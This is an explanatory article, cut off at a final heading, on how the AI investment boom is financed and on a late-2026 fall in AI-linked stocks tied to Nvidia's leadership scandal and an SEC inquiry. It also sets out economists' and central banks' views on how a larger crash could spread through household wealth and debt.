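# How a fall in AI stocks could affect AI labs and the wider economy

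## What AI stocks are and how the boom is paid for

AI stocks, or AI-linked stocks, are shares in companies whose value depends heavily on AI spending or AI sales. They include chipmakers, above all Nvidia, and hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet). They also include newer companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, which buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. There is no official list of AI stocks, and AI's share of the stock market is larger if the list includes electricity suppliers and makers of cooling equipment than if it stops at chips. Any figure for that share should therefore come with the name of whoever drew up the list.

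Most of the companies behind the best-known AI products are not publicly traded. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has raised its money from private investors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had filed confidentially by the start of June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and it made the filing public in the autumn. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which is publicly traded. All three are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. For years, most people who wanted to invest in the labs have had to buy shares in their suppliers and backers instead.

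### The vocabulary of share prices

Imagine a chipmaker with 10 billion shares, each priced at $300, and a yearly profit of $10 per share.

| Term | Meaning | The imaginary chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Share price times number of shares | $300 × 10 billion = $3 trillion |
| Index weight | A company's market value as a fraction of the whole index | $3 trillion in a $60 trillion index = 5% |
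| Price-earnings ratio | Share price divided by yearly profit per share | $300 ÷ $10 = 30 |
| Correction | A fall of at least 10% from a recent high | $300 to $270 |
| Bear market | A fall of at least 20% from a recent high | $300 to $240 |

The main US stock index, the Standard and Poor's 500, covers about 500 large companies and counts each in proportion to its market value, so larger companies move it more. If the imaginary chipmaker falls by 20% and no other share moves, the index loses 1%, and so does any fund that copies it, including those that hold people's pensions.

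At a price-earnings ratio of 30, a buyer pays for thirty years of profit at the present rate, which makes sense only if profit is going to grow. The price can therefore fall without any bad news from the company. If investors decide to pay only 20 times profit, the chipmaker's share price drops from $300 to $200, deep into a bear market, even though its profit hasn't changed.

### One dollar through the chain

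When an insurance firm pays a dollar to have Claude read its claims, the money may not go straight to Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell Claude through their cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, and keep a share of the payment. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the reseller's share as a sales and marketing cost. If the reseller keeps twenty cents (an invented figure), Anthropic books a dollar of revenue and ends up with eighty cents. US accounting rules also allow a company to book only the eighty cents.

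Labs like to publicize annualized revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gave Anthropic's projected sales for the second quarter of 2026 as $10.9 billion. Four quarters at that pace would bring in $43.6 billion, which the company has not yet earned. Annualized revenue also varies with who calculates it. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, cites a Financial Times report on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the documents, OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion below figures already in circulation. Blake attributes the gap to the method of calculation and sees no collapse in sales.

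AI labs spend more than their customers pay them, and much of the money goes to computing power. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in. With sales running at about $50 billion a year, OpenAI is spending roughly $1.90 for every dollar it takes in, and probably more, since sales were lower earlier in the year. Investors cover the difference. Other labs rely less on investors. For example, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites Financial Times figures that put OpenAI's quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million.

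The lab's payments for computing become the cloud company's revenue. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, took in $33.2 billion, up 48%, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). A lot of that money comes from ordinary business computing, but AI is behind much of the growth.

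The cloud companies then spend on the next round of chips, buildings and power equipment, mostly before anyone has rented them. This spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of it by the four hyperscalers in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
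|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

That yearly total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). It somewhat overstates AI spending because Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud arm accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect a marked increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

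Much of the money goes to Nvidia. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up from $57.0 billion a year before. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's breakdown of the filing, attributes $60.1 billion of the data center revenue to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to neoclouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter. Comparing the $60.1 billion with the hyperscalers' own spending suggests that more than a quarter of their investment goes to Nvidia. The comparison is rough, because the two quarters do not quite line up and Nvidia may count more than four companies as hyperscalers.

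Of each dollar of Nvidia's revenue, about 25 cents covers the cost of making its products, 8 cents covers research and running the company, and 67 cents is operating profit. Nvidia doesn't need investors to cover losses, and it returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks. So some of the money that investors put into a lab ends up, two steps later, as profit at a chipmaker, and other investors read that profit as proof of demand. The demand is real, but part of it will last only as long as somebody is willing to cover the labs' losses.

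Long contracts link the steps. Readings of Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public) differ on how much it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a total of $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion for computing. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. Each company signs expecting its own customers to pay, but it still owes the money if they don't.

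### Where the money comes from

A company can pay for data centers out of its profits. It can also sell new shares, which raises cash it never has to repay but leaves existing owners with a smaller share of the company. It can sell bonds (or notes, which are much the same), which are loans with interest and a repayment date that investors can trade among themselves. Or it can borrow privately from a bank or an investment fund. Loans from funds are called private credit, and outsiders see far less of their terms.

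In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet drew on operating cash, debt and new shares at once (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, but it spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure. To cover the shortfall, it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, raising far more than the $9.1 billion it was short.

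A company with a profit of $26.2 billion can run short of cash, mostly because it pays for servers before their full cost is deducted from profit. Accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life, which at Alphabet is generally six years. Buying $6 billion of servers therefore uses $6 billion of cash at once but reduces profit by only $1 billion a year. During a building boom, profit can stay high long after the cash has gone.

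Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $127.1 billion, enough to cover about 96% of its roughly $132 billion in capital expenditure. The hyperscalers can build at this pace because search advertising, online shopping and office software earn so much cash. Investors worry about how quickly free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, is shrinking. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined total at $62.4 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but not at Microsoft. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a growing divide between the biggest spenders. Partners also fund some of the construction. Meta is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana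 and Texas, while others provide the rest, and will then rent the buildings.

The labs have no search business to fund them, so they sell shares. In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a few chosen investors at a negotiated price. An investor who pays $10 billion for 1% of a lab values the whole lab at $1 trillion. These valuations can change quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and at $965 billion about half a year later. The Next Web calculated that the later valuation was roughly 22 times annualized revenue.

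In a public listing, or initial public offering, a company sells shares to the public, and the shares then trade on an exchange. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company would sell about 801 million shares and existing owners about 24 million, at between $70 and $78 each. At the midpoint of $74, Anthropic would raise about $59.3 billion before fees, and the existing owners would receive about $1.75 billion. If the price were one-tenth lower, Anthropic would raise almost $6 billion less.

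### Why the price matters to a company that is not selling

When one investor sells an Nvidia share to another, Nvidia receives nothing, so a fall in the price takes no cash out of any data center budget that day. Share prices still matter to the AI boom for several reasons.

Staff pay is the clearest example of how a company depends on its share price. Alphabet paid its employees $8.6 billion in stock in the third quarter, equal to a fifth of the cash from its operations. If its share price halved, Alphabet would have to give employees twice as many shares to keep their pay the same, or make up the difference in cash. It would also have to sell twice as many new shares to raise the same amount of money. Lenders watch the share price too, because shareholders take losses before bondholders do, and a company with a large market value can sell shares to repay a loan. When that value falls,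 lenders want more interest.

Companies also own shares in one another. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the same quarter, which reduced its reported profit but used no cash. A rising valuation can also lead to a reported loss. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes this loss to notes Anthropic had issued that were tied to the value of its stock. When the stock rose, Anthropic had to record the notes as a larger liability. Anthropic's business brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

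Spending also depends on shareholders' patience. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's earnings disappointed Wall Street in October, even as the company said of its capital expenditure, "We can fund this plan." Managers who hold much of their own wealth in the company's shares will find it harder to keep spending if each announcement lowers the price. Public share prices also affect what investors will pay for labs that are not yet listed, since an investor who can buy Nvidia shares cheaply has less reason to pay a high price for a stake in OpenAI.

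AI-linked stocks fell in the autumn of 2026, and a fall that lasted a year or more would test every link in this chain. It could affect the wider economy, including household spending, jobs, and lenders that have financed data centers. It could also affect the labs, which need investors to keep covering the gap between what customers pay and what the models cost.

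## The sell-off of October to December 2026

The main US stock index closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026. AI-linked stocks had supplied most of the year's gains, and Nvidia's market value was nearing $6 trillion. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, who heads equities at the bank UBS, still believed in AI but warned that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed," according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies that depends less on technology, was about 5% below its August peak that day.

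By Friday 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen to 6,910.39, which is 11.6% below its record and counts as a correction. It lost 3.7% that day, and the parts of the market closest to AI lost more. The Nasdaq composite, which covers the Nasdaq exchange and leans toward technology, fell 5.3%, and the PHLX Semiconductor Index of chip companies fell 10.7%, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 4.7% the following Monday. On 4 December it fell 1.5% to close at 7,297.07, having regained a little over two-fifths of its losses.

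The selling changed character along the way. The table gives the change in each index over successive stretches, calculated from closing levels.

| Period (2026) | Main US index | Nasdaq composite | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October to 13 November | −3.3% | −8.9% | +1.6% |
| 16 to 19 November | −5.1% | −5.0% | −6.2% |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | −1.9% |
| 23 to 27 November | +5.6% | +6.7% | +5.5% |
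| 30 November to 4 December | 0.0% | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Whole period | −6.7% | −12.4% | −1.5% |

Price movements until 13 November are consistent with investors moving money out of technology and into other companies, but those over the next four trading days are not. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributed the losses to worries that the AI boom might be over, yet the Dow fell further than the Nasdaq composite that week, and an index of smaller companies fell almost as far. On 19 November, more than 90% of the shares in the main index lost value. Losses on AI shares can spread this way because investors who bought with borrowed money have to raise cash and may sell whatever they own. Something unrelated to AI may also have worried investors that week. On 20 November, the selling narrowed to AI again.

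The rebound was nearly as broad as the fall. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) called the week ending 27 November the best in more than a year, but the main index was still on track for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

### Three weeks at Nvidia

Much of the news in these weeks was about Nvidia. On 29 October the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and only chief executive to that point, had had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who worked for one of Nvidia's customers in Singapore (summarized in Steele (2026), *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*). US officials have accused the woman of ties to Chinese intelligence. Washington restricts which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, so the report raised questions about whether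 chips had reached prohibited buyers and whether Congress would tighten the rules.

The board announced an inquiry on 8 November. Four days later Nvidia said that Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would stand in. The shares fell as much as 16% during the day but closed 4.3% lower, according to *Nvidia turmoil puts tech concentration risk back on advisors' radar* (Greenberg, 2026).

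On 17 November, the day Nvidia announced its record quarter, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, was investigating the company. On 20 November Reuters reported that the SEC's enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues, though it could not establish which ones. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day to $125.53. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) put the loss since the October peak at about $2.7 trillion, close to half the company's value. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges (*Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, Hürriyet Daily News).

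Investors who don't own Nvidia shares also treat its results as proof of demand for AI, so doubts about its accounting, even unfounded ones, lead them to doubt the AI boom as well.

On 23 November, after President Donald Trump had pressed for Jensen Huang's return, Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive. Days earlier, its chair had said the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, their biggest one-day gain since 2003. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, gained more than $2 trillion in value (The Straits Times, 2026, *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*). Nvidia must have accounted for nearly $1 trillion of that, since it was worth about $3 trillion the Friday before.

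These moves are hard to explain by Huang's value to Nvidia alone. A 31.5% rise would reverse a 24% fall, but Nvidia closed only 4.3% lower on the day he left. Part of the fall probably came earlier, because Steele describes the resignation as seeming inevitable for days, and part came later as the price kept sliding. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) also reports that the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that Huang posed no national security risk. Investors could read that as a sign that Washington would go easier on the company. By the close on 23 November the shares stood about 13% above their price before the accounting report, although the accounting inquiry was still open.

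The relief did not last. Huang faced hostile questions from senators of both parties on 3 December. The next day the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia was likely to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the regulator. A few days earlier, Kress had said the report was nearly complete and on track (Perwitasari, 2026, *GLOBAL MARKETS-Stocks Slip on Nvidia Filing Delay*). Companies file late for many reasons, but investors are less likely to assume a harmless one when a company is under an accounting inquiry. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%. They had already been about 34% below their October high on 1 December.

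### What did not fall

On 20 November, the worst day of the sell-off, most shares outside technology rose. General Mills, which makes Cheerios, gained 3.7%, and the homebuilder Lennar gained 1%. Similarly, on 4 December more shares in the main index were rising than falling even as the index was down 1.5%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

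This can happen because the index weights companies by market value. The technology sector fell more than 3.8% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). If technology makes up about a third of the index, that fall accounts for most of the day's loss, and hundreds of small gains elsewhere do little to offset it. But the losses were not limited to technology. Six of the index's 11 sectors closed lower on 4 December, and nearly everything fell from 16 to 19 November.

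The sell-off did not seem to worry households. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment rose sharply in November, helped by cheaper gasoline and better expectations for business after the midterm elections. The university published that figure on 20 November, so it cannot reflect that day's losses. The preliminary December survey is better evidence because it came after the correction, and it showed a further improvement. Sentiment was still below its February level, before the war with Iran, and higher sentiment does not guarantee that consumers will keep spending.

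Markets abroad fell more where they were more exposed to AI. Seoul's Kospi and Tokyo's Nikkei each fell more than 5% on 20 November. Both closed before New York opened, so they were reacting to Thursday's losses there. European indexes also fell sharply. The gap between Asia and Europe was wider on 4 December, when the Kospi lost 5% and the Nikkei 2.7%, while London's FTSE 100 gained 0.5%. The Associated Press's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) attributes the Asian losses to those markets' heavier emphasis on AI and technology. The Kospi depends heavily on two makers of memory chips, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. In Tokyo, shares in the investment group SoftBank, an early backer of OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one session.

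Investors were also choosing between AI companies by then. On the day SoftBank and Oracle sank on reports of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, shares in OpenAI's rival Anthropic briefly reached their highest price since the company's November listing before slipping to a loss of about 1%.

### The causes on offer

News reports from these weeks give at least six reasons for the fall.

The most popular explanation for the sell-off is doubt about whether AI spending will be profitable. Reuters described investors as worried about heavy borrowing for AI and thin returns on it. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told the Associated Press that the idea of unlimited AI spending holding up the stock market was ending, though he did not think the wider bull market was over. The spread of the losses beyond Nvidia supports this explanation. On 20 November the chipmakers Micron and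 AMD fell 13.9% and 13.3%. Corning, which makes optical cable for data centers, fell 10.9%, and Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment, fell 15.3%. If investors had been worried only about Nvidia's management, its competitor AMD might have gained.

The second explanation is the scandal at Nvidia. The main index fell for seven sessions in a row up to 20 November, starting on the day Huang resigned. The jump when he returned is even harder to explain without the scandal. CoreWeave rose 22.3% that day and an index of chip companies rose 14%, though nothing about AI's long-run profits had changed over the weekend. But the scandal came too late to have started the decline. By Ma's count, 20 November ended Nvidia's seventh straight losing week, so three of those weeks were over before the New York Times published its story.

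The third explanation is political. In the midterm elections in early November, candidates who wanted to slow the construction of data centers won federal and state races. Fewer data centers would mean fewer orders for chips, cable and power equipment, so this explanation predicts losses at the same companies as doubts about AI spending do, and the two are hard to tell apart. One difference is that the elections seem to have cheered up consumers even as they unsettled AI investors.

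The remaining three explanations are interest rates on government debt, the Federal Reserve and the war with Iran. All three concern the wider economy, and the main index reached its record in spite of them, which weakens them as explanations. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the return investors get for lending to the government for a decade, was at least 5.28% throughout 6 October, 4.93% on 20 November and about 5% on 4 December.

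High yields push share prices down because they make distant profits worth less today. Ignoring risk, $100 due in ten years is worth about $59.80 now at a yield of 5.28%, and about $61.80 at 4.93%. The change in yields between the peak and the trough should therefore, if anything, have raised share prices by a few percent. The sell-off itself probably caused some of the fall in yields, as investors moved from shares to safer government bonds. High yields may still have left the market fragile, particularly for companies that borrow to build, and share prices can take time to respond.

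The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, meets on 8 and 9 December, and traders see a roughly 95% chance that it will raise its interest rate by a quarter point. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and slow the economy, which hurts most companies, not AI companies in particular. The expected rise would therefore explain the broad selling of 16 to 19 November better than the narrow selling before and after it.

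The war began in February, more than seven months before the record. It affects share prices mainly through oil, because higher oil prices raise inflation and strengthen the case for higher interest rates. Brent crude has ranged between about $72 and $114 a barrel since the war began, but it was close to $92 on both 20 November and 4 December, and was falling on the later date.

### Why one episode cannot isolate AI sentiment

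It is hard to measure how much a loss of faith in AI moved share prices in autumn 2026, because much else changed at the same time. A common way around this problem is to look at single days, on the theory that a price move within hours of a piece of news is probably a response to it. This works badly when several pieces of news arrive together. Between the afternoon of 3 December and the close on 4 December, investors learned of Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia's likely filing delay, OpenAI's missed revenue target and an unexpectedly weak jobs report. The US National Security Agency and a group of technology firms were also urging companies to adopt stronger cryptography, and bitcoin fell below $50,000 for the first time since 2024.

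The effects of interest rates and AI news can be partly separated for that day. The jobs report led traders to expect two further rate rises in 2027 instead of three, which ought to help shares in general. Most shares did rise, but technology shares fell. Interest rates therefore can't explain that loss, which almost certainly came from news about AI companies. It is less clear how much of it came from Nvidia's late filing and how much from OpenAI's sales. The difference matters because Nvidia can fix a late filing in a week or two, while weak demand for AI would reduce the value of every data center now under construction.

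The rebound of 23 November is the clearest single event, because the news was about one person at one company. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, took it as proof that Huang is "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade." The rebound also fits the view that AI sentiment was to blame. Nervous investors may have sold the whole sector because its most visible figure had gone, then bought it back when he returned. In that case, the scandal triggered the move and the nervousness explains its size. Share prices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

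Some of the causes also overlap. An accounting inquiry at Nvidia is partly about demand for AI. Voter opposition to data centers makes AI spending less likely to pay off, and so do yields near 5%, because so much of the building relies on debt. Estimating how many points of the fall came from each cause, such as the scandal or the elections, would therefore give false precision.

Comparing countries partly solves this problem. London's stock market did not have Seoul's chipmakers and did not share Seoul's losses on 4 December, although investors in both markets had the same news about the Federal Reserve and the war. This is decent evidence that the day's losses came from AI and chips. The comparison cannot show whether the problem was specific to Nvidia or shared across the industry, since Korean memory makers also sell to Nvidia.

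The episode has also been short. The hyperscalers reported their latest spending plans in their third-quarter results, before the steepest losses, and have not yet had to publish new ones. Lenders and company boards have had a few weeks to react to lower prices, and prices partly recovered in that time. US stock trading moves to 23 hours a day, five days a week, late on 6 December, so the next news about Nvidia will affect share prices even if it breaks overnight.

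## The view that a crash would do wide damage

The autumn sell-off wiped trillions of dollars off the value of shares, and households and lenders have so far reacted calmly. But several economists and financial officials think a larger and longer fall would cut household spending, spread through debts that outsiders can barely see, and hit an economy that the government and central bank could do little to help.

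### Gopinath's estimate

The best-known estimates of this damage come from Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In an essay published in The Economist on 15 October 2025, she imagined US shares falling as far as they did in the dot-com crash, the collapse of internet stocks that began in 2000. Ara's *What if the AI bubble bursts* (2025) includes the full text.

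US households would lose more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of the country's yearly output (its gross domestic product, or GDP). Foreign investors would lose over $15 trillion, about a fifth of the rest of the world's GDP. The dot-com crash cost foreign investors around $2 trillion, or $4 trillion in today's money. Gopinath estimated that US households would respond by spending less, which could cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points. Any fall in investment would reduce GDP growth further.

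She assumes each household would react only mildly. Consumption makes up about two-thirds of US GDP, so a 3.5% drop is roughly $670 billion a year, or a little over three cents of lost spending for every dollar of lost wealth. The total is large because households own so many shares.

The US economy usually grows by about 2% a year, so a 2-point hit would stop growth. By May 2026 Gopinath had raised her estimate of the hit to roughly 2.5 points, according to Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026). "We're talking about a recession just purely coming from a wealth shock," she said.

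The weak point in Gopinath's estimate is the phrase "as far as in the dot-com crash," because people measure that crash differently. Her essay gives no percentage. Spoken Goods' *The Indicator from Planet Money* (2025), a summary of a radio interview with her, puts the fall in shares at 50–60% over two years. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *What If?*, used 26% and put household holdings of shares and mutual funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025, which implies a loss of about $13 trillion, roughly a third less than Gopinath's. The Economist's own staff estimated in *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* that households would cut spending by 1.6% of GDP. They still thought this was enough to cause a US recession, because the job market was already weak.

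### How the damage would spread

The argument begins with doubts about profits. In November 2026 Gita Gopinath said that companies around the world were investing close to $1 trillion in AI in 2026, and that in such a competitive market she found it hard to see how they would all earn it back (IANS, *Gita Gopinath warns of correction in AI boom*, 2026). The European Central Bank warned that a boom built on debt can end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026). Around 2000, many telecom companies went bankrupt before demand arrived for the networks they had built. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that profits could also come late or that public trust in AI could weaken (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

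A fall in share prices would affect more people now than in 2000. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports that about 62% of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they owned stocks. Another survey found that 54% of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts. But these surveys don't measure how much people own, and losses in a small account do little to change what its owner spends. According to The Economist, households have also grown used to saving less than they did before the pandemic. A crash could push them to save more just when businesses need customers.

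Pension funds and insurers are exposed too. Two IMF economists, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), warned in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that these institutions increasingly rely on the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to sell at the same time.

Economic growth also depends on AI investment. When a company cancels a data center, builders, electricians and equipment makers lose work. People who expect a crash to do wide damage disagree about how much that matters. The Economist's staff expect the fall in consumer spending to hurt the US far more than the fall in investment, since much of the investment goes on chips imported from Taiwan, and canceling an order for those chips reduces Taiwan's output far more than America's.

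On this view, the main difference from the dot-com crash, which fell mainly on shareholders, is debt. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a review of 14 circular financing deals since 2023, in which AI companies invest in or lend to one another and promise to buy from one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Suppose a chipmaker buys a stake in a lab, and the lab agrees to rent computing from a cloud company that has borrowed to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the lab runs short of money, the chipmaker loses a customer and part of its investment, and the cloud company loses the lab's payments but still owes its lenders.

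Finally, the Federal Reserve and Congress might have less room to respond than they did in 2001, when the Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year and Congress cut taxes. Gopinath thinks record government debt would limit any similar stimulus today. The Fed is also fighting inflation. Minutes published in November show that some of its policymakers had floated a half-point rate rise for December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). But inflation would probably limit the Fed less than this suggests, because a crash large enough to cause a recession would also bring inflation down, giving the Fed both a reason and the room to cut rates.

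Gopinath notes that the dollar tended to rise in past crises, even when the trouble began in America, because frightened investors bought dollar assets. Foreigners who lost money on US shares therefore got some of it back through the exchange rate. She doubts that this would happen again, because the dollar fell in 2025 when tariffs and government spending should have lifted it, and because political pressure on the Fed has made foreign investors nervous. Some of the investors who left shares in the autumn of 2026 seem to have moved into US government bonds, which is a little evidence against her view.

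### How strongly the officials word it

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK's financial system, published its latest warning in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November 2026. The committee called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought it "increasingly likely for stress in one area to propagate to another." It described how trouble would spread but didn't forecast a crash.

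Earlier warnings from the committee focused more on prices. In July 2026 it said that valuations of AI companies "have also become more stretched," and that a fall in AI stocks could bring a "sharp" correction, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. It also noted that investors were borrowing significantly more to buy shares (Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026)). Its plainest statement about likelihood came in October 2025, when it wrote that the "risk of a sharp market correction has increased" (Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025)). The main US index then rose for most of the following year.

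The IMF's wording on this risk has varied. Its October 2026 report on global financial stability put an AI-driven market correction first among three rising risks, ahead of higher government bond yields and cyberattacks. Vamvakidis and Wu say that policymakers have "much less room to support the economy" after a shock than in the past. They add that the damage would depend on weaknesses already in the financial system, a condition that press coverage tends to omit.

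In April 2026 the IMF had said that the effect of an AI investment slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently." It was considering a narrower case, a slowdown brought on by the war with Iran, so this is not quite a reversal. Six months earlier, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) had said that markets "appear complacent" and that prices of risky assets were well above what the IMF's models could justify. The report also warned of "disorderly corrections," as quoted by Pete Schroeder of Reuters.

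The IMF's stress test gives some idea of how large a shock banks could absorb, though its adverse scenario is a general downturn rather than an AI crash specifically. Most banks cope in that scenario, but banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year ago.

### Three claims that people run together

Newspapers often combine three separate claims into a single warning that the AI bubble is about to burst and ruin the economy. The claims are that prices are too high, that a fall is near, and that a fall would be very harmful, and each could be true without the others.

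In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. Prices kept rising for more than three years. Even at the bottom of the crash that followed, in 2002, the main US index was higher than on the day of the speech. Greenspan may well have been right to worry about prices, but anyone who bet on an early fall because of his remark lost a good deal of money.

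The claim that a crash would do wide damage doesn't depend on shares being overpriced. If a war or a spike in interest rates halved fairly priced shares, households would be just as much poorer. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimates how consumption would change if the main US index fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. It projects "substantive declines" without needing to predict that such a fall would happen.

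| Holder | Are prices too high? | Is a fall near? | Would a fall be very harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita Gopinath | Probably; she doubts that all the firms can earn enough | A fall will come, but nobody can tell when | Yes, a recession from lost wealth alone |
| IMF | Yes in October 2025; in 2026 it called expectations "optimistic" | The risk is rising; no date | Yes, if existing weaknesses amplify it |
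| Bank of England | "Stretched" | Said in October 2025 that the risk had increased; no date | It could spread widely in a severe shock |
| Mitra and Rapach | They study the risk and make no forecast | No forecast | Yes, for household spending |
| Baker | Yes, a bubble | It has begun | Yes, and more so the longer the bubble lasts |

The last row covers Dean Baker, an American economist who has long argued that AI stocks are in a bubble. He is the only one in the table who says the fall is already happening. The officials have good reason to avoid dates, since a central bank that named one might cause the panic it was warning about. But leaving out dates makes their warnings hard to prove wrong, because a statement that risk has increased is consistent with both a crash and a year of record highs.

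Some officials don't accept even the first claim. In October 2025, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said she saw few signs of a financial bubble, while the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was comparing share prices with those of the internet boom (Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025)).

### What they made of the autumn falls

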